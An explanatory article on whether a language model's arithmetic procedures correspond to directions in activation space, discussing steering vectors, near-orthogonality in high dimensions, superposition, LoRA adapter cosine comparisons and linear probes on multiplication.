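# Arithmetic algorithms as directions in a neural network's activation space

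## What it means for an arithmetic procedure to be a direction

A procedure, or algorithm, is a sequence of operations for computing an answer. Most arithmetic problems have one answer but can be solved by several procedures. For example, at least three common procedures give 49 × 51 = 2,499.

Long multiplication computes 49 × 51 digit by digit. Multiplying 49 by the 1 in 51 gives 49. Multiplying 49 by the 5 starts with 5 × 9 = 45, which puts down a 5 and carries a 4. Then 5 × 4 = 20, and adding the carried 4 makes 24. The result is 245, which becomes 2,450 when shifted one place to the left. Adding the two rows gives 2,499. Splitting a factor replaces 51 with 50 + 1 and adds two easier products, 49 × 50 + 49 × 1 = 2,450 + 49. Rounding with correction starts from the nearest round number, 50. Since 49 is 50 − 1 and 51 is 50 + 1, the product is 50² − 1, or 2,500 − 1.

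The procedures also differ in their likely mistakes. Dropping the carried 4 in the long multiplication gives 2,099, splitting the factor and forgetting the smaller product gives 2,450, and rounding without the correction gives 2,500. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, study these three procedures in language models and note that rounding suits factors close to a round number, splitting suits a product like 47 × 60, and long multiplication suits one with no helpful structure, like 87 × 96. The procedures can overlap. Splitting 51 into 50 + 1 produces the same two partial products as long multiplication, so the two differ only in their digit-level work. Splitting 49 into 40 + 9 instead gives 2,040 and 459, which don't appear in the long multiplication.

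When a neural network outputs an answer such as 2,499 without showing its steps, anyone who wants to know how it got there has to look at its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. One hypothesis is that each arithmetic procedure has its own direction in activation space, that the directions for different procedures are nearly orthogonal, and that adding one of them to the network's activations makes it use that procedure. The closest published evidence for near-orthogonality comes from Balter and colleagues, who trained a separate set of weight changes for each procedure and found those changes nearly orthogonal. Because weight changes are different from activations, this result doesn't establish that the activation directions are also nearly orthogonal.

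### Activations, directions and steering

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or digits. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of d numbers called an activation. Treating this list as a vector in d-dimensional space gives it a length and an angle to other vectors. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists the width d as 4,096 for Meta's language model Llama 2 7B.

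Most language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in two steps, leaving out normalisation:

x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from other token positions, and the feed-forward block processes each position separately. Because both blocks add their output to the existing activations, a vector that layer 10 writes is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

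A direction is a vector of length 1. An activation's component along a direction is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so for two directions it equals the dot product. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they point opposite ways.

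Suppose a residual stream has only three dimensions and the activation is h = (2, 1, 4). The direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) represents rounding, and w = (0.8, −0.6, 0) represents long multiplication. The component of h along u is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and along w it is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. The cosine of u and w is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so they are orthogonal. Adding 3u to the activation gives (3.8, 3.4, 4), which raises the component along u from 2 to 5 and leaves the component along w at 1. Orthogonal directions are useful in practice because an intervention along one doesn't change the component along the other. If the direction for long multiplication were instead (0, 1, 0), whose cosine with u is 0.8, the same addition would raise the component along it by 2.4.

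Adding 3u is an example of steering, and a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour is called a steering vector. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, give the general form h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength and sign. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love" and added the scaled difference while the model continued a sentence that began "I hate you because". The model's output described the other person as disgusting without the vector and as beautiful with it, although the weights were the same in both runs.

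### Values, operations and procedures

A model's activations encode many features of an arithmetic problem, most of them unrelated to procedure. When a model reads 6 + 8, some direction or set of directions may encode the value 14, and the activation will move along it when the operands change. Another direction may encode the operation, separating multiplication problems from addition problems. A procedure direction would have to separate solving 49 × 51 by rounding from solving it by long multiplication, even though the operands, operation and answer are the same.

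It is hard to show that a direction represents the procedure and not the values of the numbers, because the problem tends to determine which procedure a model uses. If a model rounds on 49 × 51 and multiplies digit by digit on 87 × 96, a classifier can tell the two activations apart just by detecting whether both factors are near 50.

Scale is another difficulty. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes "presence-coding" features from "value-coding" ones, which represent quantities, such as coordinates, along linear directions. The number 14 seems to need value-coding, whereas a procedure, at least in the simplest version of the hypothesis, is either in use or not. But on a strict reading of linearity, scaling a feature should scale its vector. Twice as much positive sentiment makes some sense, but it is not obvious what twice as much rounding would mean, unless the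 component along its direction measures something like how far the network has committed to the procedure.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis bundles together four claims, any of which can be false while others are true:

1. The reading claim: some direction has a component that shows which procedure the network is using.
2. The steering claim: adding a direction changes the procedure the network uses.
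3. The geometry claim: the directions for different procedures are near-orthogonal.
4. The discovery claim: such directions also exist for procedures that nobody has named.

The most common mismatch is between reading a procedure from a direction and steering the model with it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the formation of a representation from its use. A representation is formed if a linear function can recover some property from the activations, and it is used if later computation depends on it. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression trained on activations, tests only formation. It might distinguish rounding from long multiplication without error even though later layers ignore the component the probe relies on.

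The steering claim is also harder to test for arithmetic than for sentiment. Steering a model from hate to love changes the words it writes, but steering it perfectly from long multiplication to rounding and adjusting leaves the answer the same. The evidence therefore has to come from intermediate values in the activations, the pattern of errors, or any written steps.

The geometry claim can fail even when probes detect each procedure perfectly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector that a network adds when a feature is present from the vector a probe uses to detect it. For example, if rounding adds (1, 0) to an activation and long multiplication adds (0.6, 0.8), the two added vectors have a cosine of 0.6. The probe vector (1, −0.75) still gives exactly 1 for rounding and 0 for long multiplication, and (0, 1.25) does the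 reverse. This works because each probe vector is orthogonal to the other feature's added vector, even though the added vectors are not orthogonal to each other. The best vector for detecting a procedure therefore need not be the best one for inducing it.

The categories that people bring to a network may not be the ones that its activations separate. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. The model had encoded the board linearly, but relative to the player about to move. Long multiplication is likewise a category from schoolbooks, and a network could divide up its arithmetic quite differently.

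### Near-orthogonality by default

Most of the geometry claim follows from the space being high-dimensional. If we fix one direction and draw another at random, we can rotate the axes so that the fixed direction becomes (1, 0, …, 0). Rotation doesn't change angles, so the cosine between the two directions is the first coordinate of the random unit vector. The squares of its d coordinates sum to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d.

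The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In three dimensions the standard deviation is 0.58, and two random vectors are rarely close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.02 between a vector for rounding and a vector for long multiplication would therefore be typical of two unrelated vectors. Even a cosine of 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, is more than six standard deviations from zero.

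By this measure, steering vectors for different behaviours are often not orthogonal. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 among vectors for three prompt cues in Gemma-3 12B, a Google model. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), the vectors for three kinds of tool call have cosines between 0.32 and 0.64. The geometry claim is therefore substantive, since vectors for related behaviours can point in substantially similar directions. Only large cosines are informative, though, because small ones are expected even without any structure.

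Researchers have sometimes inferred more from small cosines than that. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) takes low similarity between vectors for different reasoning behaviours as a sign of distinct mechanisms. The paper also supports the distinction with steering experiments, which are better evidence than the angles. Lee and colleagues describe a similar correction. One group found that vectors for independent concepts were orthogonal under a specially chosen inner product, but later work weakened the finding by showing that random concepts are nearly orthogonal too.

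Two vectors can do the same thing even when the cosine between them is small. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes training steering vectors for the same function, such as division by four, from different random starting points. The resulting vectors had low cosines with each other. Other researchers have found large families of mutually orthogonal vectors that all have the same effect.

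The figure 1/√d also assumes that vectors point evenly in all directions, and real ones frequently do not. Luisto measured the cosines between the input vectors that models assign to different tokens and found an average of 0.27 for GPT-2 and 0.53 for DistilBERT, far above zero. The cosine also depends on how a researcher builds the vectors. Suppose that the average activations for two procedures and for a neutral set of problems are mutually orthogonal and equally long. Subtracting the neutral average from each of the other two gives vectors with a cosine of 0.5, because they share the subtracted part. If a researcher instead subtracts the overall average of three procedures from each of them, the three differences sum to zero, and when they are equally long each pair has a cosine of −0.5. A claim of near-orthogonality therefore needs a stated baseline, ideally the cosine between vectors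 built the same way from arbitrary groups of problems.

### Superposition, or how many directions fit

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with d, a result that a UC Irvine problem sheet sets as an exercise. University of Washington's *Lecture 7* gives an explicit bound. If m vectors are drawn with coordinates that are random signs divided by √d, the chance that every pair has a cosine of magnitude at most ε is at least 1 − m²e^(−ε²d/2). With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the chance is better than even for 19,000 vectors, more than four times the number of dimensions. With ε = 0.2, it is better than even for more than 10¹⁷ vectors.

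Far more directions can fit in a space when they are deliberately arranged than when they are chosen at random. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) estimated a tolerance of 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B from the similarities between its token vectors. At that tolerance, Guha's formula for random vectors gives about 277 directions, while the formula fitted to optimised vectors gives about 40 million. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the optimisation runs used at most 32,000 vectors. Guha also notes that it bounds what could fit, not what the model has learned.

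*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers a well-known theory of why networks would use this room. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. It adds that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost orthogonal directions, an arrangement called superposition. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, every direction not quite orthogonal to it also shows a little activity. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, such interference is rare and does little harm.

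Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network had to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list, passing the result through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and can filter out small amounts of interference. When all features were usually present, the network stored only the most important ones, one per dimension and at right angles to each other. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more elaborate arrangements. Garg and colleagues have since shown more generally that if at most k of m features are active at once and linear probes must recover them all, a width on the order of k² log m is enough. The number of stored features can thus grow exponentially with the width, but increasing the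 number active at once requires much more width.

Superposition gives only weak support for expecting procedures to be nearly orthogonal. A network with a dozen multiplication procedures and 4,096 dimensions has enough room to make all of them exactly orthogonal to one another. Interference with everything else the model represents is a more serious concern. Procedures that are never used together on the same problem also seldom interfere with each other, which removes much of the pressure to keep them at right angles. Two such procedures could point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1.

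### From concepts to procedures

Researchers have found linear codes for many concepts, including the sentiment of a film review, the latitude of a city and the truth of a statement. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step, itself promotes such codes when the model is trained to predict the next token. Lee and colleagues note that this theory covers only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

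The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models place on a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. The weak form, that some features are directions, is safe to assume, but it is not evidence about features nobody has tested. Lee and colleagues report that in the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map takes a country to its capital, but no such map takes a company to its chief executive. The difference apparently depends on how often the two names occur together in the training text. If linearity can hold for one kind of fact and fail for another, a result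 about sentiment is weak evidence about rounding.

Procedures also differ in kind from concepts. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the input text, so a feature such as whether a review is positive has a value even if no model reads the text. Whether 49 × 51 is "done by rounding" is not a feature in this sense, because the text doesn't determine it and two networks may differ. For a given network, the procedure does depend on the input, so it could behave like a feature of that network, but the definition doesn't guarantee that any activation represents it.

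Computer programs illustrate the difference between carrying out a procedure and recording which one is in use. A program that always rounds has no variable recording that it rounds, because the procedure is in the code, as a network's may be in its weights. A program that first checks whether the factors are near a round number and then branches has such a variable, at least briefly. A program that runs parts of several procedures in parallel and combines the results has no single choice to record. Long multiplication takes many steps, which a network may spread over several layers and token positions, in which case the activation at any one place holds only something like "carry 4".

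The hypothesis is most plausible if the network switches between procedures. Some signal must then carry the choice to the layers that act on it, and Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect that signal to be linear. A typical layer begins with a linear function, so a neuron can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. But the network may not need a separate label for the procedure. The direction that encodes "both factors are close to 50" could trigger the rounding steps directly. Adding that direction to the activations for 87 × 96 might then start a rounding procedure on a problem that does not suit it.

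## Three ways to multiply: adapters trained on each procedure

To test whether a language model has separate machinery for rounding, splitting and long multiplication, Balter and colleagues built problems that suit different procedures and a way to tell which procedure a model tends to use. They studied two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3-VL-30B and Qwen3-VL-235B, which have 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. They trained each model on worked examples of one procedure at a time and compared the resulting weight changes.

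### Problems that favour one procedure

The main test set has 1,000 multiplication problems in three roughly equal groups. In the rounding group, the factors lie within 10 of a base such as 50, 100 or 250. The splitting group has factors that end in zeros, are multiples of 25 or break cleanly into tens and ones. The long multiplication group has factors with large digits that cause many carries, or factors far from any round base. The dataset's page, cjerzak's *MultimodalMathBenchmarks*, lists 701 problems for training, 155 for validation and 144 for testing.

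A formula scores the work each procedure needs and labels each problem with the lowest-scoring procedure. Suppose the factors have n and m digits, of which s and t are not zero. Long multiplication scores n × m, the number of digit multiplications, plus a small amount for carrying. Splitting scores the smaller of m × s and n × t, plus the additions that combine the partial products, with reductions for easy factors such as those ending in zero. The score for rounding depends on how far the two factors lie from a shared round base. For 47 × 60, long multiplication scores 2 × 2 = 4 before carrying is added, while splitting scores at most 2 × 1 = 2, because 60 has only one non-zero digit. For 87 × 96 both start at 4, so the choice between them depends on how the formula weights carries against additions. Balter and colleagues kept a problem only if the lowest-scoring procedure beat the runner-up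 by a fixed margin.

These labels record which procedure would take the fewest steps on paper. A neural network needn't find the same one easiest.

The problems also vary greatly in difficulty. Balter and colleagues measure difficulty by "arithmetic load", the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits, which is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36. On a separate benchmark of 10,000 problems, the 30B model's fitted accuracy falls to 50 per cent at a load of 51, and the 235B model's at 74. The 144 test problems have a mean load of 177, yet the models solved 49.3 and 57.6 per cent of them in text form, so the set presumably mixes easy problems with very large ones.

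### Scoring the opening words

Balter and colleagues estimated each model's preferred procedure without having it write anything. They gave it a problem, appended an opening line that describes a procedure, and measured the probability the model assigned to that line. The opening for long multiplication begins "Column method: start with the ones digits", and the one for rounding begins "Round and adjust: use a nearby round base". A neutral opening only introduces a step-by-step solution. None of the openings includes the numbers in the problem, so the same lines work for every problem, whether the model receives it as text or an image.

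The score is the average loss per token, ℓ = −(1/T) Σ log p(token), where T is the number of tokens in the line and each probability is conditional on everything before that token. A lower loss means more probable words. Balter and colleagues averaged over several paraphrases of each opening and subtracted the loss of the neutral one:

| Opening line | 30B, text | 30B, image | 235B, text | 235B, image |
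|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | −0.506 | +0.916 | +1.473 | +1.459 |
| Rounding | −0.444 | +1.652 | +1.879 | +2.211 |
| Long multiplication | −0.440 | +0.978 | +2.341 | +2.272 |

Splitting has the lowest loss in every column, and Balter and colleagues conclude that the models favour it. In the 30B text column, though, its loss is only 0.06 per token lower than rounding's, which would make a ten-token splitting line 1.9 times as probable as a rounding line of the same length. The standard errors are 0.01 to 0.02, but they reflect only the variation from problem to problem. The loss varies much more with wording. Within a single problem, the losses for paraphrases of the same procedure have an average standard deviation of 0.39, so a different choice of paraphrases could easily have put another procedure first.

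In 235B, every procedure scores worse than the neutral line. The neutral line resembles the way chat models usually begin an answer, while the lines describing the procedures are terse and unusual, so these scores don't mean that the model avoids all three procedures. The average loss for splitting is 6.38, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 590 per token, against 1 in 135 for the neutral line. The probe therefore compares sentences that the model would hardly ever write. Balter and colleagues acknowledge that the probe measures compatibility with a described procedure and doesn't directly read out the model's algorithm.

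If the models used the procedure that suited each problem, the opening with the lowest loss should tend to match the group that the problem came from. It matched for 34.0 per cent of the problems in 30B text, 33.3 per cent in 30B images, 28.5 per cent in 235B text and 30.6 per cent in 235B images. Choosing splitting every time, or guessing at random among the three equal groups, would give about 33.3 per cent. With a standard error of about 4 points on 144 problems, none of the four rates differs clearly from chance.

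Balter and colleagues also swapped in openings written in a different style, and the match rates moved by at most three points. They take this as a sign that the probe detects more than familiar wording. But a match rate that is at chance before and after the swap is not evidence that a signal survived it.

The probe does respond to the numbers to some extent. Thirty trap problems contain a misleading familiar cue, such as factors that look easy to round but need an awkward correction. On the traps aimed at rounding, the 30B model gave the rounding line 34.5 per cent of the probability shared among the three procedures and the neutral line, up from 26.5 per cent. Balter and colleagues also compared a correct intermediate step with a plausible wrong one, such as a slightly wrong partial product. Both models gave the correct step a lower loss on every text problem. They can evidently follow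 the steps of all three procedures, but this test doesn't show which one they would use.

### Training an adapter for each procedure

The adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. If a weight matrix W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, the adapter adds ΔW = BA, where B is d_out × r, A is r × d_in, and r is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, A and B together have about 262,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. Balter and colleagues don't state their rank, but they used the default settings of a training service called Tinker, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives the default rank as 32.

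A program wrote about 1,000 worked solutions for each procedure, none of them to problems in the test set. The rounding solution for 399 × 399 starts from 400 × 400 = 160,000, subtracts 400 twice and adds 1. The splitting solution for 99 × 40 adds 90 × 40 and 9 × 40. The long multiplication solution for 79 × 78 works through each digit and carry to get rows of 632 and 5,530. Balter and colleagues trained one adapter per procedure on each model and tested all three on the same 144 problems, giving 432 comparisons with the original model.

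In 432 comparisons with the 30B model, the adapters made 113 correct answers wrong and 1 wrong answer right. In the 235B model, they made 117 correct answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right. Assuming the original models had the accuracy reported for the same problems in text, the adapters cut average accuracy by about half, from 49 to 23 per cent in the 30B model and from 58 to 31 per cent in the 235B model.

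The adapters also changed which opening line had the lowest loss, in 313 of 432 comparisons for 30B and 291 of 432 for 235B. These totals aren't good evidence of steering on their own, because they don't show whether the changes went towards the procedure that the adapter had learned. Picking one of the three opening lines at random would change the result in two thirds of cases, or 288 of 432.

### A router, or damage from the training text

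Balter and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because the adapter overrides the original model's "well-tuned internal router", which selects a suitable procedure for each problem. If the model has such a router, it is more plausible that its procedures correspond to directions in activation space.

If the adapters do harm by overriding a good choice of procedure, most of the harm should fall on problems that don't suit the adapter's procedure. With three adapters and three groups of similar size, those problems make up about 288 of the 432 comparisons. The pooled totals don't show how the harm is distributed, but an even spread over all 432 would be evidence against a router.

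Balter and colleagues trained a fourth adapter on text formatted like a worked solution but without the arithmetic of any particular procedure. Nearly all the changes it made to correctness were also for the worse. They conclude that pushing a model towards synthetic solutions of any kind disrupts its routing. But if formatting alone does similar harm, the lost accuracy is no longer evidence for a router, because a model without one could lose accuracy in the same way. Balter and colleagues report no counts for this adapter, so it is hard to say whether imposing a procedure did extra damage.

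Other experiments make it plausible that the training text caused the damage. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B on mathematical solutions written by another model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 94.0 to 87.6 per cent, although the solutions were not restricted to one procedure. When they used reinforcement learning on the model's own solutions, accuracy stayed at 93.7 per cent. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written solutions can work better than training on correct human ones, even when the former end in wrong answers, and attributes this to their being closer to what the model would write anyway. Solutions from a fixed program are presumably quite far from that. Accuracy fell much less on GSM8K than in multiplication, however, so unfamiliar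 text may not be the whole explanation. Many of the multiplication adapters' training problems also had only two or three digits, while some of the test problems must have been far larger.

The opening-line probe also provides little evidence for the router, because the procedure it favoured matched the problem no more often than chance. The model may not be choosing among these three procedures at all. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that when the small model Qwen3.5-2B multiplied without written steps and got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent by chance. None of the three procedures obviously produces that pattern.

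A better test would be to train each adapter on the model's own correct solutions, sorted by procedure. If accuracy then did not drop on problems suited to the adapter's procedure but fell on other problems, a router would be the natural explanation.

### Cosines between the adapters

For the geometry, Balter and colleagues flattened each adapter's ΔW, across all the matrices it changes, into one long vector. They computed the cosines between these vectors for different procedures, and then retrained adapters for the same procedure from different random seeds:

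| Adapters compared | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication and splitting | 0.073 | 0.041 |
| Long multiplication and rounding | 0.125 | 0.059 |
| Splitting and rounding | 0.119 | 0.034 |
| Average for different procedures | 0.106 | 0.045 |
| Same procedure, different seeds | 0.255 | 0.148 |

The evidence that the procedures are separate is the gap between the last two rows, which is 0.150 for 30B and 0.103 for 235B. The cosines between procedures are small, but that alone isn't evidence, because the cosines between two adapters for the same procedure are also small.

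LoRA itself makes the cosines small. Training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values. If the loss has gradient G with respect to the full matrix W, a first step of size η sets B to −ηGAᵀ, so the update is ΔW = −ηGAᵀA. The factor AᵀA confines the update to the r input directions, out of d_in, that the random matrix A spans. A second run with the same data but a different random A has the same G, but its update is confined to a different set of r directions. The cosine between the two updates is therefore about r/d_in, or 0.008 for a rank of 32 and a width of 4,096.

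Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, use this ratio as a reference for 150 adapters, each trained on a different Wikipedia article. In their setup the ratio was 0.0018 and the average cosine was 0.0066. They warn that a small cosine doesn't by itself show that two adapters hold different things. Longer training lets A move towards useful directions, which raises the cosine by an amount that depends on the setup. For adapters trained on the same task from different seeds, *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports 0.026, Nikolich and colleagues report 0.07 to 0.36 depending on the learning rate, and Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, report 0.424 for image models. An average of 0.106 between procedures would be high in the first of these studies and low in the last.

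The retrained adapters also allow a rough correction for the seed. Suppose each update is the sum of a repeatable part, which depends on the training data, and a part that depends on the seed and is unrelated from run to run. If the updates are equally long, the cosine between two runs of one procedure equals the repeatable part's share of the squared length. Dividing the cosine between procedures by this share gives the cosine between their repeatable parts. This is 0.106/0.255 = 0.41 for 30B and 0.045/0.148 = 0.30 for 235B, or angles of about 66 and 72 degrees. On this estimate, the repeatable parts of the three procedures' updates are distinct but some way from orthogonal.

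The correction also weakens the evidence that 235B separates its procedures more strongly than the other model does. Balter and colleagues base that claim on the lower cosines between procedures in 235B. But cosines between adapters trained on the same procedure are lower there too, so much of the difference reflects less repeatable training.

All of this assumes that the adapters for different procedures started from different random values of A, and Balter and colleagues don't say whether they did. Nikolich and colleagues found a cosine of 0.996 between adapters trained with two similar methods from one seed, but at most 0.36 between adapters trained with one method from two seeds. A shared seed would have raised the cosines between the three procedure adapters, and their true separation would be larger than the table suggests.

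### Procedure, numbers or wording

Even a reliable gap might come from other differences in the training data rather than from the procedures. The rounding adapter learned from factors close to round bases, the splitting adapter largely from factors with trailing zeros or easy tens, and the long multiplication adapter largely from numbers with many carries. The solutions for each procedure also use different stock phrases. Two runs of the rounding adapter therefore share their procedure, kind of numbers and wording, while a rounding adapter and a splitting adapter differ in all three.

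Any of these differences could produce a gap. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) explains why runs on the same data resemble each other. The runs begin with the same gradient. In a simplified model of training, every update therefore has a positive component along the same downhill direction, which makes the average cosine between runs positive. The argument applies to any fixed set of examples, whether or not they teach a procedure.

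Pulici and colleagues trained some adapters on questions about one Wikipedia article combined with the text of another. The distances between these adapters correlated with how different the texts were (0.217) but hardly at all with how different the articles behind the questions were (0.033). The multiplication adapters may likewise differ because of the numbers and phrases in their examples.

To separate these explanations, one could train all three adapters on the same problems, each learning 49 × 51, 47 × 60 and 87 × 96 by its own procedure. One could also train two rounding adapters, one on factors near 50 and the other on factors near 400. If these two resembled each other more than the adapters that shared problems did, the procedure would explain the gap. Randomly rewording the solutions would control for the stock phrases.

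### From weight updates to activations

Orthogonal weight updates can still change activations in the same direction. The simplest update has rank one and can be written ΔW = baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, it adds (a·x)b to the output, so a determines how strongly the update changes the output for that input, and b is the direction of the change.

The inner product of two matrices is a dot product over all their entries, and for two rank-one updates it factorises:

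⟨b₁a₁ᵀ, b₂a₂ᵀ⟩ = Σᵢⱼ (b₁ᵢ a₁ⱼ)(b₂ᵢ a₂ⱼ) = (b₁·b₂)(a₁·a₂)

The cosine between the updates is therefore the cosine between the b vectors times the cosine between the a vectors. It is zero if either pair is orthogonal.

If a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and b₁ = b₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the first update is a matrix with rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0), and the second has rows (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). Their non-zero entries are in different positions, so their inner product is 0 and the updates are orthogonal. But for the input x = (2, 3), the first adds (1.2, 1.6) to the activation and the second adds (1.8, 2.4). Both are positive multiples of (0.6, 0.8), so the updates move the activation in the same direction.

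If two rank-one updates have a cosine of 0.9, both factors in that product must be at least 0.9 in size, so the updates must write along very similar lines. A low cosine, however, leaves the angle between b₁ and b₂ undetermined. At rank 32, the inner product is a sum of 32 × 32 such products, which can also cancel one another.

This makes the difference in training problems a more serious concern. If the rounding adapter responds when both factors are near a round number, and the splitting adapter responds to trailing zeros, their a vectors could be nearly orthogonal because they detect different kinds of numbers. Their updates would then be nearly orthogonal too, even if both adapters wrote the same direction into the activations, perhaps one that makes the model write out a worked solution.

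Nikolich and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained the same method from two seeds. The leading output directions, which correspond to b, had a cosine of 0.99, while the leading input directions, which correspond to a, had a cosine of only 0.07. The product is 0.07, which matches the cosine between the full updates at the lowest learning rate. Averaging the two adapters' updates barely changed the loss, which suggests that the adapters had learned much the same solution.

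*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* measured the effect through a whole network. It compared 15 adapters, differing only in their random seed, that help Qwen3-Omni 30B predict the brain activity of people watching films. The cosine between two adapters' weight updates averaged 0.026. On real inputs, the changes that two adapters made to the output of a single module had a cosine of 0.151. Because these changes feed into later layers, the accumulated changes to the activations became more similar with depth, with a cosine of 0.355 after one layer, 0.595 after sixteen and 0.860 at layer 32, where the study reads out its predictions.

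The cosine also treats different layers as unrelated. If one adapter changes only layer 10 and another only layer 20, their flattened updates share no non-zero entries, so their cosine is exactly 0 even if both add the same vector to the residual stream. Orthogonality also doesn't guarantee that adapters stay separate when merged. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) forced adapters to be strictly orthogonal and found that this alone did not keep their meanings distinct.

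The brain study shows that adapters' weight updates can have a cosine of 0.03 while their effects on activations have a cosine of 0.86. Those adapters all learned the same task, however, so adapters for rounding and long multiplication might not move activations in the same direction. Testing this would require running the multiplication adapters on the same problems and comparing the changes in activations, with retrained copies of each adapter as the baseline.

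## Reading the procedure from a model's activations

Balter and colleagues compared the weights of their adapters, whereas Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, studied language models' activations during multiplication. They had the models write out long multiplication, tested whether each model actually added the partial products it had written, and trained a linear probe on the activations to predict the outcome of that test.

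### Testing whether the written steps matter

The experiment used about 3,000 multiplications of two-digit numbers and three open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The prompt specified long multiplication and included a worked example. A model that solves 62 × 79 correctly in this format writes 558 (9 × 62), then 4,340 (70 × 62), then their sum, 4,898.

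The model could get 4,898 by adding the two partial products written above it, or directly from 62 × 79 without using them. To tell these apart, Hong and colleagues changed a written partial product by a random amount of up to 9 in either direction and let the model continue. If 558 becomes 561, a model that adds the written numbers gives 4,901, while one that doesn't use them still gives 4,898. They changed each partial product in a separate run, and labelled the model as following long multiplication if its answer equalled the changed sum in at least one of the two runs. They labelled every other case "direct parametric recall".

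They classed 66.3 per cent of Qwen3-8B's solutions as following the procedure, 60.4 per cent of Gemma's and 38.4 per cent of Llama's. The larger Qwen3-14B followed it less often than Qwen3-8B (45.6 per cent) but was slightly more accurate (80.5 against 76.3 per cent).

The test also assigns the recall label to models that don't recall the answer. A model that tries to add 561 and 4,340 but gets 4,891 receives this label, so an addition error is counted as recall. A model that silently works out 80 × 62 − 62 = 4,898 also receives it, although it is using rounding with correction. The test therefore separates correctly adding the written partial products from everything else, but doesn't distinguish among the other procedures.

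In about two thirds of the Llama solutions that count as following the procedure, the written sum doesn't equal the total of the two partial products. It is odd that the model failed so often to add the original pair, because a solution gets this label when the model adds a changed pair of numbers exactly. Hong and colleagues interpret the errors as slips in an otherwise genuine calculation, but some of the labels may be wrong, or reflect chance, since the models' responses were random samples.

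### A probe for following the procedure

Hong and colleagues trained their probe on the activation at the token just before the sum, the last point where the model can either add the partial products or bypass them. They tried several layers and chose layer 21 for Qwen3-8B, 27 for Gemma and 28 for Llama. The final classifier averages the predictions of ten probes trained on resampled data, so it doesn't define a single direction, although averaging the ten weight vectors would give one.

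Across multiplication and two unrelated tasks, the probes were right on 83 to 91 per cent of held-out examples. For multiplication, always guessing the more common label would be right 60 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The probes clearly beat that baseline, but they might be detecting only whether the model is about to get the answer right.

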